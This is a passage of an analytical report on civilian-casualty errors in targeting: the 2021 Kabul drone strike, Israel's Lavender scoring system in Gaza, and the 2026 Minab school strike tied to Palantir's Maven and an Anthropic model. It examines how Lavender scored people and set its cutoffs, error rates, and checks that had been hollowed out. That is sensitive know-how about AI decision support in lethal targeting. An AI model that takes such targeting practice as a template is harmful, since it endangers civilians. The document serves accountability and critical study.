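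One witness told Central Command's investigators that, after the strike was approved, new intelligence arrived that the target would delay the attack until the following day. The team went ahead because they didn't want to lose sight of the car. If they believed the Corolla was the target in the report, they should also have believed they had another night. The drones could have kept watching while someone tried to confirm who the driver was.

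More time might also have revealed the children. Said's team found physical evidence of a child on the video from two minutes before the launch. Lambert (2021), in *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, quotes him as saying it was "100% not obvious" and that "you have to be looking for it". According to CBS News, nobody noticed it live. Trees and an overhanging roof hid part of the courtyard. One analyst saw more movement coming from the house but said there was no time to react.

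The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was also watching. In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand cite three sources who said the agency warned just after the launch, seconds before the missile hit, that civilians were present, possibly including children in the car.

The strike team quickly learned of its error. Central Command released 66 partly redacted pages of its investigation in January 2023, after the New York Times sued for them. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of nine witnesses heard in the immediate aftermath that the strike might have killed civilians. One said this was about 20 minutes after the strike, and another said about 25. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead.

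A Central Command spokesman said that day that the military was assessing possible civilian casualties but had "no indications at this time", and that large secondary explosions showed the car had carried explosives. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and repeated the argument about explosions, Good Morning America reported. Investigators later decided that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball. Officials had treated the explosion as proof of a bomb, but it was weak evidence, because a missile that hits a car beside a gas tank produces a fireball whether or not the car holds a bomb.

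McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published a reconstruction of the strike. General Said found no sign that officials had twisted information, and the witness statements don't establish what Milley or the spokesman had heard. The official account stayed the same for nearly three weeks despite the doubts of the people watching the screens.

### The view from overhead

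A drone camera can show that a man is carrying something heavy but may not show what the object is. It can also miss things that a person standing in the street would notice at once.

On 16 July 2014, during a war in Gaza, Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather at a harbour compound where the forces had bombed a container the day before. At about four in the afternoon, drone operators saw several figures run into the compound and identified them as fighters. The first missile killed one of them. The others fled along a public beach, where a second missile killed three more. The dead were Ismail, Ahed and Zakaria Bakr, all aged 10, and Mohammed Bakr, aged 11. Four other children were injured.

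Journalists' photographs from the ground clearly showed that the figures were children. Israel's lawyers argued that nobody could have known this from the aerial video, and an expert who reviewed it agreed that it was very difficult to tell. This excuses the operators, but it also means that the video was an inadequate precaution. The forces had used it to confirm that no civilians were present, which they could not do if it was too unclear to distinguish a boy from a man. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar error with the missing IFF replies.

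Where the forces lacked information, they probably relied on what they expected to see. A naval intelligence officer testified to "a feeling we hit adults", based on how the figures ran. The forces also believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept civilians out of the compound, but there is no record that anyone used the drone to check. Before the second missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they were worried about civilians on the beach, but they apparently got no answer. The military prosecutor closed the case without charges, and Israel's High Court rejected the families' petition in 2022.

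In another Israeli case, on 5 January 2009, officers mistook firewood for rocket-propelled grenades in a grainy drone image. They ordered shelling that killed 21 members of the Samouni family at a house where Israeli soldiers had told about 100 relatives to shelter. The battalion on the ground knew about the instruction to shelter there, so calling the battalion could have changed how the officers interpreted the image.

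An experiment by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods suggests why people don't make such calls. Volunteers managing a simulated emergency had live aerial images as well as spoken and written reports. They trusted the images more and cross-checked less, and nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared only in the reports. The Kabul team's response to the news of a delayed attack fits this pattern, although one witness's account of a single decision can't establish the cause.

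Airwars found similar errors in American records from Iraq and Syria. In Ramadi in 2015, a strike killed a child whom the targeting team had taken for "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers saw a small person when they replayed the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television. In Raqqa in 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours and then killed at least seven civilians whom they had wrongly judged to be carrying weapons. A better screen might have prevented the Ramadi error. The Raqqa error is more like the one in Kabul, where observers watched for hours without correcting their first interpretation.

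These cases came to light because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for drone video. Nobody has a comparable list of attacks that the same cameras helped stop.

### The inspector general's review

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second investigation by someone outside the strike team's chain of command. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, spent 45 days on it and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The Pentagon published a one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), and kept the full report secret.

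Said found that the team had sincerely but wrongly believed the car was an imminent threat. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

The communication problem came partly from equipment and layout. The support teams operating the drones could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat. An analyst with a doubt had to type it and hope that someone busy watching the video would read it in time.

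Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a review of how they check for civilians before firing. *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (Associated Press, 2021) reports that he suggested a "red team", people who challenge the strike cell's conclusions. A red team could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from the air. It would help most if it could also call for new evidence and delay the strike, because sceptics watching the same video would have the same obscured view of the courtyard.

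He limited the recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities, reasoning that planned strikes allow days of preparation. The Raqqa case and the long record of civilian deaths in planned American drone strikes suggest that this scope was too narrow.

### A mistake without a punishment

Said's report left decisions about discipline to the commanders. On 13 December 2021 the Pentagon announced that the two senior commanders who reviewed it had recommended no action against anyone (Hadley, 2021, *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*).

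Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's employer, had already asked how the review could, as he understood it, find that there had been a mistake but that nobody had acted wrongly. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch (2021) called the decision "not surprising" but "still deeply troubling" and urged Congress to consider reforming military justice. The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the family, said the released pages showed that personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

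Said argued in the strike team's defence that they had made an honest mistake and had only hours to absorb what he had studied for weeks. Punishing them for firing might also have made the next team more willing to let a real bomber through, much as penalties in the shooting experiments made participants more willing to let armed men go.

But commanders can discipline people for skipping a check without punishing the decision to fire. The Gettysburg's investigators did something like this when they held the captain responsible for what he could have found out before the shot. Investigators applying that standard to Kabul would have asked why the team did not follow up the report of a delay, or why an analyst had to raise doubts by chat. The answers may be in Said's secret report. The Pentagon's inspector general finished a separate evaluation in August 2022, which is also secret. That same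 month, the Pentagon announced wider reforms to protect civilians.

The government had promised to help relocate 144 people, including Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues. According to their lawyers, by August 2022 it had brought 11 of them to the United States, and 32 were still waiting in Afghanistan.

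## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza

In the autumn of 2023, Israeli intelligence officers had a list of tens of thousands of suspected militants in Gaza. Software called Lavender had produced it by scoring how closely people there resembled known members of armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name he handled, whereas the strike team in Kabul had studied one driver for eight hours.

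That account comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call that drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of it.

### The order of 7 October

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 250. At one o'clock that afternoon, Israel's military leadership loosened its rules for air strikes, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials (Kingsley, 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*). Mid-ranking officers could now attack the lowest-ranking fighters, even at home with their families, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit was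 often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. A senior officer said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake.

The military soon ran short of targets. It had long kept a "target bank" of people and places that analysts had researched in advance. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. The air force used up much of the bank within days. Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so officers had no ready list of them.

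Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets, including tunnels, rocket launchers and the family homes of suspected militants, while Lavender marks people. A third program, Where's Daddy?, used phone tracking to tell officers when a marked person had entered a particular place, often the family home. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day. He was describing Gospel, but critics often quote the figure in arguments about Lavender.

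### How Lavender scores people

Human Rights Watch (2024) reconstructed Lavender's method, called positive-unlabelled learning, from a lecture and a book by two Israeli intelligence officers. Engineers give an algorithm data on people whom the military already considers militants, along with unlabelled data on a general population. The algorithm finds characteristics that these people share and scores everyone else on them. Officers then choose the score above which a person may become a target.

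Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise someone's score, and so can changing phones or addresses often, which many civilians do in a war. The training data also includes no confirmed civilians, so the algorithm cannot easily learn which similarities to militants are innocent. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team's examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers, which would have trained the algorithm to mark others like them.

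The IDF disputes that any such scoring takes place. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), said that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described ranking people and setting a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes he was talking about Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post.

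The IDF's description also has some outside support. Kingsley, citing 16 soldiers and officials, describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. A database can also hold scores, so both descriptions may be accurate.

### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Sources in the +972 investigation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | The IDF denies that such a kill list existed |
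| About 10% of those marked were not militants | Several officers; the exact number is not given | No independent figure |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One senior officer, "B." | The Washington Post reports three minutes to five hours |
| The only human check was that the target was male | Several officers, including B. | One person told The Washington Post that this was so at certain times |
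| Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant | Two officers, one for each figure | Kingsley reports an order allowing up to 20 |

The best-known claim, that checking each target took 20 seconds, comes from one man, B., describing his own work. He was referring to a single stage, in which he listened to a voice to confirm that the target was male. Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of how many civilians would die.

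The officers' accounts differ on timing. +972 Magazine reports that the military approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the home-tracking programs, but only some weeks later. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

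### Review on paper and in practice

The IDF publicly describes its procedure in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026). An intelligence analyst must examine the evidence independently and decide whether a person or object is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. Analysts may not rely solely on a person's presence in Lavender, however accurate the tool is.

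The dispute is mostly about whether officers followed these rules. At least eight officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm him. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on a listing alone.

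The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock, and that many of them vetted suggestions from Gospel and Lavender. At the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to validate a Lavender prediction. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person familiar with the work thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

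The most direct rebuttal of the 20-second claim is in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026). They judge that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post investigation for this.

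The three-minute minimum is a good reason to doubt that 20 seconds was normal. But the same investigation describes strikes without corroboration and periods when soldiers checked only that the target was male, which they could easily do in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues are probably right about Lavender's use overall, but their source does not rule out B.'s account of what some officers did in the first weeks.

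### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of 37,000 people were not militants, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700. The 10% comes from a test in which intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Applying that result to the whole list involves some doubtful assumptions:

- The sample was large enough. If staff checked 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.
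- The checkers were right. They may have relied on some of the same intelligence as Lavender, and would then have repeated some of its mistakes. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a looser category than "member of its military wing".
- Officers used the same cutoff score for the sample and for the full list. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the cutoff.

The last assumption is especially doubtful, because B. also said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days without enough high-scoring targets. A rough model shows how much lowering the cutoff could matter. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an intelligence database from May 2025 that named 47,653 suspected militants. Suppose that this list was complete and correct, that Lavender scored all 2.3 million people in Gaza, and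 that 10% of the 37,000 people it marked were not militants. Lavender would then have found 33,300 militants and wrongly marked about 1 in 600 of everyone else, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 3.5. The table holds that sensitivity constant and varies only the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Militants marked | Others marked | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 23,800 (50%) | 600 | 2% |
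| As reported | 33,300 (70%) | 3,700 | 10% |
| Looser | 38,100 (80%) | 9,900 | 21% |
| Looser still | 42,900 (90%) | 33,000 | 43% |

Moving from the second row to the last adds 9,600 militants and 29,300 other people. The real figures are unknown, but an accuracy test at one cutoff provides little information about the people officers add by lowering that cutoff.

The 3,700 is also not a death toll, because some of those people may never have been attacked, and an attack on any of them could have killed others in the same building. The error rate leaves out mistakes about where a target was. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to another armed group, Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

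### A check that most errors pass

Officers checked the target's sex because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake. But the check could not catch any of the men whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

If half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove 1,850 of them and lower the share of errors on the list from 10% to about 5%. If only a tenth were women, it would remove 370 and lower the share to about 9%. The second figure is probably closer, because Lavender marked people who resembled known militants, who were all men. B. also said most of its mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

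Listening to the voice for five minutes instead of 20 seconds would not help if the officer was still checking only whether it was a man's. A useful check needs evidence that is independent of Lavender's score and that distinguishes militants from the civilians who resemble them. Overhearing a man discuss his role in the military wing meets both conditions, but matching his face to a photograph in the Lavender database confirms only that he is the person Lavender marked. The Washington Post reports that soldiers used facial recognition this way, and that some worried nobody had confirmed the people were still active militants.

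Better checks might have taken less time than the size of the list suggests. Three hundred people working twelve-hour shifts could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in just over ten days. In practice it would have taken longer, because the same staff also had to vet Gospel's suggestions and only some of them would have been qualified to judge intercepted calls in Arabic.

One officer defended the limited checking of targets by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". Israeli troops were preparing to enter Gaza, and any fighter who survived might later shoot at them. But a junior militant asleep at home was not about to attack anyone, so another day of checking would seldom have allowed an attack. The time pressure came mainly from the pace commanders wanted.

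B. also defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Other officers described a vengeful mood in the units choosing targets. More time for human review might not have helped if the reviewers were angry enough to approve anyone. Finding out whether Lavender was more reliable would require comparing its errors with those of officers judging the same people. The closest public evidence is an internal audit that found one of the military's language-processing tools less accurate than a human officer.

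### Speed and the rules of engagement

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that haste left human review in Gaza with little substance. In nuclear warning, they say, a missile's flight time limits the time for deliberation, whereas in Gaza superiors created the time pressure by pushing reviewers to keep up with the software and judging them by how many targets they produced. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that AI decision-support systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

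Amoroso and colleagues rely heavily on +972's reporting, but other evidence supports their account of the pressure. Five officers told Kingsley's team that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. Amoroso and colleagues also offer automation bias as an explanation, which is less convincing because, by the officers' account, the military told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Training reviewers to be more sceptical of software would achieve little while their orders required them to accept its results.

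The lawyers also argue that because Israel knew about the 10% error rate, it accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people who were not lawful targets. This argument is too broad, because it would apply to almost any large air campaign, including one that used no software. Even if only 1 identification in 1,000 were wrong, 37,000 strikes would still be expected to include 37 mistakes. A better objection is that the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and officers skipped checks that could have caught many of the errors.

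Kahn and colleagues briefly state the opposing view, that commanders' rules mattered more than the software or time pressure. The timing supports this view, because the order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the military reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists.

The number of bystanders allowed per strike can affect civilian deaths more than misidentification does. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. With a 10% error rate, 100 such strikes would kill 90 militants, 1,000 bystanders and 10 misidentified men. A perfect review would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 civilians. If the rules instead allowed strikes only on homes with five civilians, and officers found 100 of those, 500 fewer civilians would die even with the same error rate.

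The limit on civilian deaths was also only as reliable as the estimate of how many people were in a building, which officers often guessed from phone use across the whole neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, a strike that the IDF said was aimed at a tunnel hit a house in Gaza City where 52 members of the Malaka family were sheltering. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Phone use in the largely emptied district would have suggested that only a handful of people were there, an error that reviewing Lavender's scores could not have caught.

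A rule that lets officers bomb the homes of junior militants has little effect if the officers do not know who those militants are. Lavender gave officers names, and Where's Daddy? alerted them when those people were home. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* therefore argues that artificial intelligence amplified failures in military doctrine and practice but did not cause them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

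B. said his superiors shouted for more targets, and that officers lowered the confidence cutoff when they ran out. The demand for speed therefore affected both how carefully officers checked each name and how much evidence was needed before a name reached them. The civilian limit explains most of the bystander deaths in the example above, while the lower cutoff and cursory checks better explain why officers would attack the wrong men.

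Commanders later tightened the rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. By late January they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. The military used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in Gaza in October and November, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May. The new rules probably explain only part of the drop, since the military was also conserving ammunition. By April 2024, according to +972 Magazine's sources, it had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

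## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

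The school was a deliberate, stationary target, and the time pressure came from an order. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming aerial assault, which compressed the time for finalising targets, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nearly everything known about the cause of the error comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

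### From naval base to school

In 2013 the school's building and the base shared one compound. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that by 2016 a fence separated them. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. Later images show a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink. The school was fully separated from the base by about 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and markings where pupils lined up. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Military Times.

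The base next door stayed in use. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The active base explains why planners wanted to attack the area, but not why missiles hit the school. The missiles seem to have gone where officers aimed them. Central Command worked out the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had coded the school building as a military target. One person quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said the building was an approved target that officials had identified as a factory.

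The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour into the bombing. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons were pupils, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside the front door when the first missile hit. Both boys died. At night, the same mistake would have destroyed an almost empty building. If the records for a factory or depot were old, attacking it only after dark would have been an easy precaution, even for staff who had no time to check them.

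### A note in the wrong system

The American military gives each potential target a number and makes one agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. For the Minab site, that agency was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a system from the 1980s that often relies on people typing in changes. MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a single uncorrected entry could expose the school to attack and also keep it off the no-strike list.

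In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and entered remarks about them in a digital tool. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the tool was not linked to MIDB, and the remarks never reached a commander. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but no one corrected the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) has asked the Pentagon why the school stayed on the target list for years after the 2019 warning.

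The strike is usually explained by old imagery. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite pictures that were seven years old and did not show the school. But pictures from early 2019 should have shown it, because its pitch and painted walls are visible in the commercial image from 2018. Perhaps the pictures were older or less clear than officials said. Reviewers may also have seen a naval facility because the file was labelled as one. That would be confirmation bias, like the Kabul analysts' reading of water containers as explosives, and newer pictures might not have prevented it. Later reviews would also have added little, since every reviewer began with the same label.

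Outdated records were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating critical information on several thousand outdated targets there took more than a year. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs", but its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years late. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which focused on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

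The New York Times compares the strike to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

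### Warnings set aside for speed

After analysts list a building as a possible target, they may not review it again until someone considers striking it, according to a former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The checks just before the war were therefore the best remaining chance to notice the school.

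One of these checks is target vetting, in which officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, look at any new imagery and review disagreements about what the target is. American doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether commanders started the vetting process. Even full vetting might have missed the 2019 remarks, because they were in another system, and a recent picture would have been more useful.

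Commanders also had warnings. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that databases contained alerts that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, for "expediency" according to two sources. Analysts had not managed to update every record in time. In *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, Aydogan (2026) adds that they updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified.

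Checking mobile launchers first makes military sense, because their recorded positions soon go out of date. But if a launcher has moved, the missile will often hit empty ground. When a building changes hands, its coordinates are still correct, so the missile hits whoever is using it now. Fixed sites near towns therefore needed checking for changes in who was using them, and a queue ordered only by military threat would put many of these sites last.

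A record flagged as old may still be correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 targets carried such an alert and that 1 in 100 of those 600 had passed into civilian use. A commander who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time but would still attack six civilian sites. Analysts could check each of the 600 by comparing an old picture with a recent one and searching for the place online. At half an hour each, this would take 300 hours, or one ten-hour shift for thirty analysts, if recent pictures already existed.

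Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This is a serious argument for a large first wave, which might have been severely weakened by removing every target with an old record, but a much weaker argument for including any one unchecked building. The United States also chose when to start the war and could have finished the checks first, although a longer wait might have lost it the advantage of surprise. Central Command had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March, an average of roughly 400 a day after the opening, so planners could have left a doubtful building for a later list.

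It is unclear what the speed achieved. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower opening might have gone no better, but commanders who accept a greater risk to civilians for the sake of speed should have good reason to expect that it will help them win.

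### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Military staff use it to examine sites, plan strikes and follow operations on one screen. During planning for the Iran war, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped choose the weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

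Part of Maven runs on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times says it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, complains that the early public debate neglected Maven, the system used for the targeting, and focused on whether Claude had picked the school.

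The claims about saved time refer to different tasks. Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, referring mainly to sifting data. Officials involved in the investigation said that preparing lists of proposed targets, with an explanation of how each fitted the operation's aims, used to take hours and now took several minutes. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that staff had to finish in days work that had once taken weeks or months, and that they reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in that time.

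The third reduction probably did the most damage. Assembling a list in minutes instead of hours need not reduce the time for checking what a building is, although a person who compiles the list by hand may at least open each record. Reassessing 1,000 places in a few days leaves little time for each unless many people share the work. Commanders could have used the hours saved on sorting data for more verification, but those hours went to meeting the demand for targets.

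In March the Pentagon designated Maven a program of record, which gives the system long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. By one count, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

At Minab, nobody needed software to identify an object in an image, because the database already contained the coordinates and the wrong description. Critics often cite old Pentagon results, published in 2024, that measure how well Maven performs that task. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%.

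### A check that users assumed they had

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and investigators could not establish why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from the terms of the contract.

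If a system does not look for outdated records, it is a mistake to treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a record is current. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake with missing IFF replies, and the remedy is similar. Staff could test the system before the war on a few sites that they know have changed, to see whether it flags them.

The reports that staff trusted a warning system that did not exist and that commanders overrode real warnings seem to conflict, but they may have involved different people and different software. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* places the alerts in MIDB and MARS, the databases that feed the targeting process. If a commander approved a record despite an alert, and the alert did not follow the record into Maven, people who used the record there would have seen no warning. No published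 account confirms that this happened, but it would explain how both reports could be true.

The site went through the usual sequence of human review by analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but the extra approvals helped little because almost all of these people relied on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building is an IRGC facility can judge whether attacking such a facility is lawful, but usually has no independent way to learn that it is a school. Civilian protection specialists, who might have mapped the surroundings, never looked at the site, after cuts that had left Central Command with only one of them.

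### Competing accounts of the cause

| Who gives the account | Main cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and former officials quoted in March by The New York Times and Albergotti | Old data and human error; new technology is unlikely to be to blame | Why the last checks missed the error |
| Officials involved in the investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times | Old data, compressed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven | How many people relied on Maven, and for what |
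| CNN's sources, quoted by Cohen | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Whether later reviewers saw the warnings |
| Palantir | The government's data; no evidence of a software fault | Why users expected a check that Palantir says was not its job |

All of these accounts are compatible with a human failure to update the record, and nothing published shows that software independently decided to attack a school. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list already. Over-reliance on Maven would explain why the error went uncorrected, but not how it arose.

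The investigators' account deserves more weight on that point because the statements that cleared the technology came within three weeks of the strike, before the main investigation had finished. However, the account relies on unnamed officials who said they could not share everything, and it does not establish whether Maven affected the building's priority. The site went into Maven with the wrong label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day, but Central Command had already made the IRGC's navy a priority, so a planner using a spreadsheet might have ranked the building the same way.

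Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up Project Maven in 2017, blames neglect of targeting as a profession. He said the profession declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. His view makes Maven seem less the cause than a way to handle more targets with a workforce already too weak to maintain its records.

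### The UN finding and the unpublished report

The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Asked about the strike, a senior administration official said that the United States "does not target civilians".

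That reply addresses a charge of deliberately attacking children, not the charge of failing to check. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

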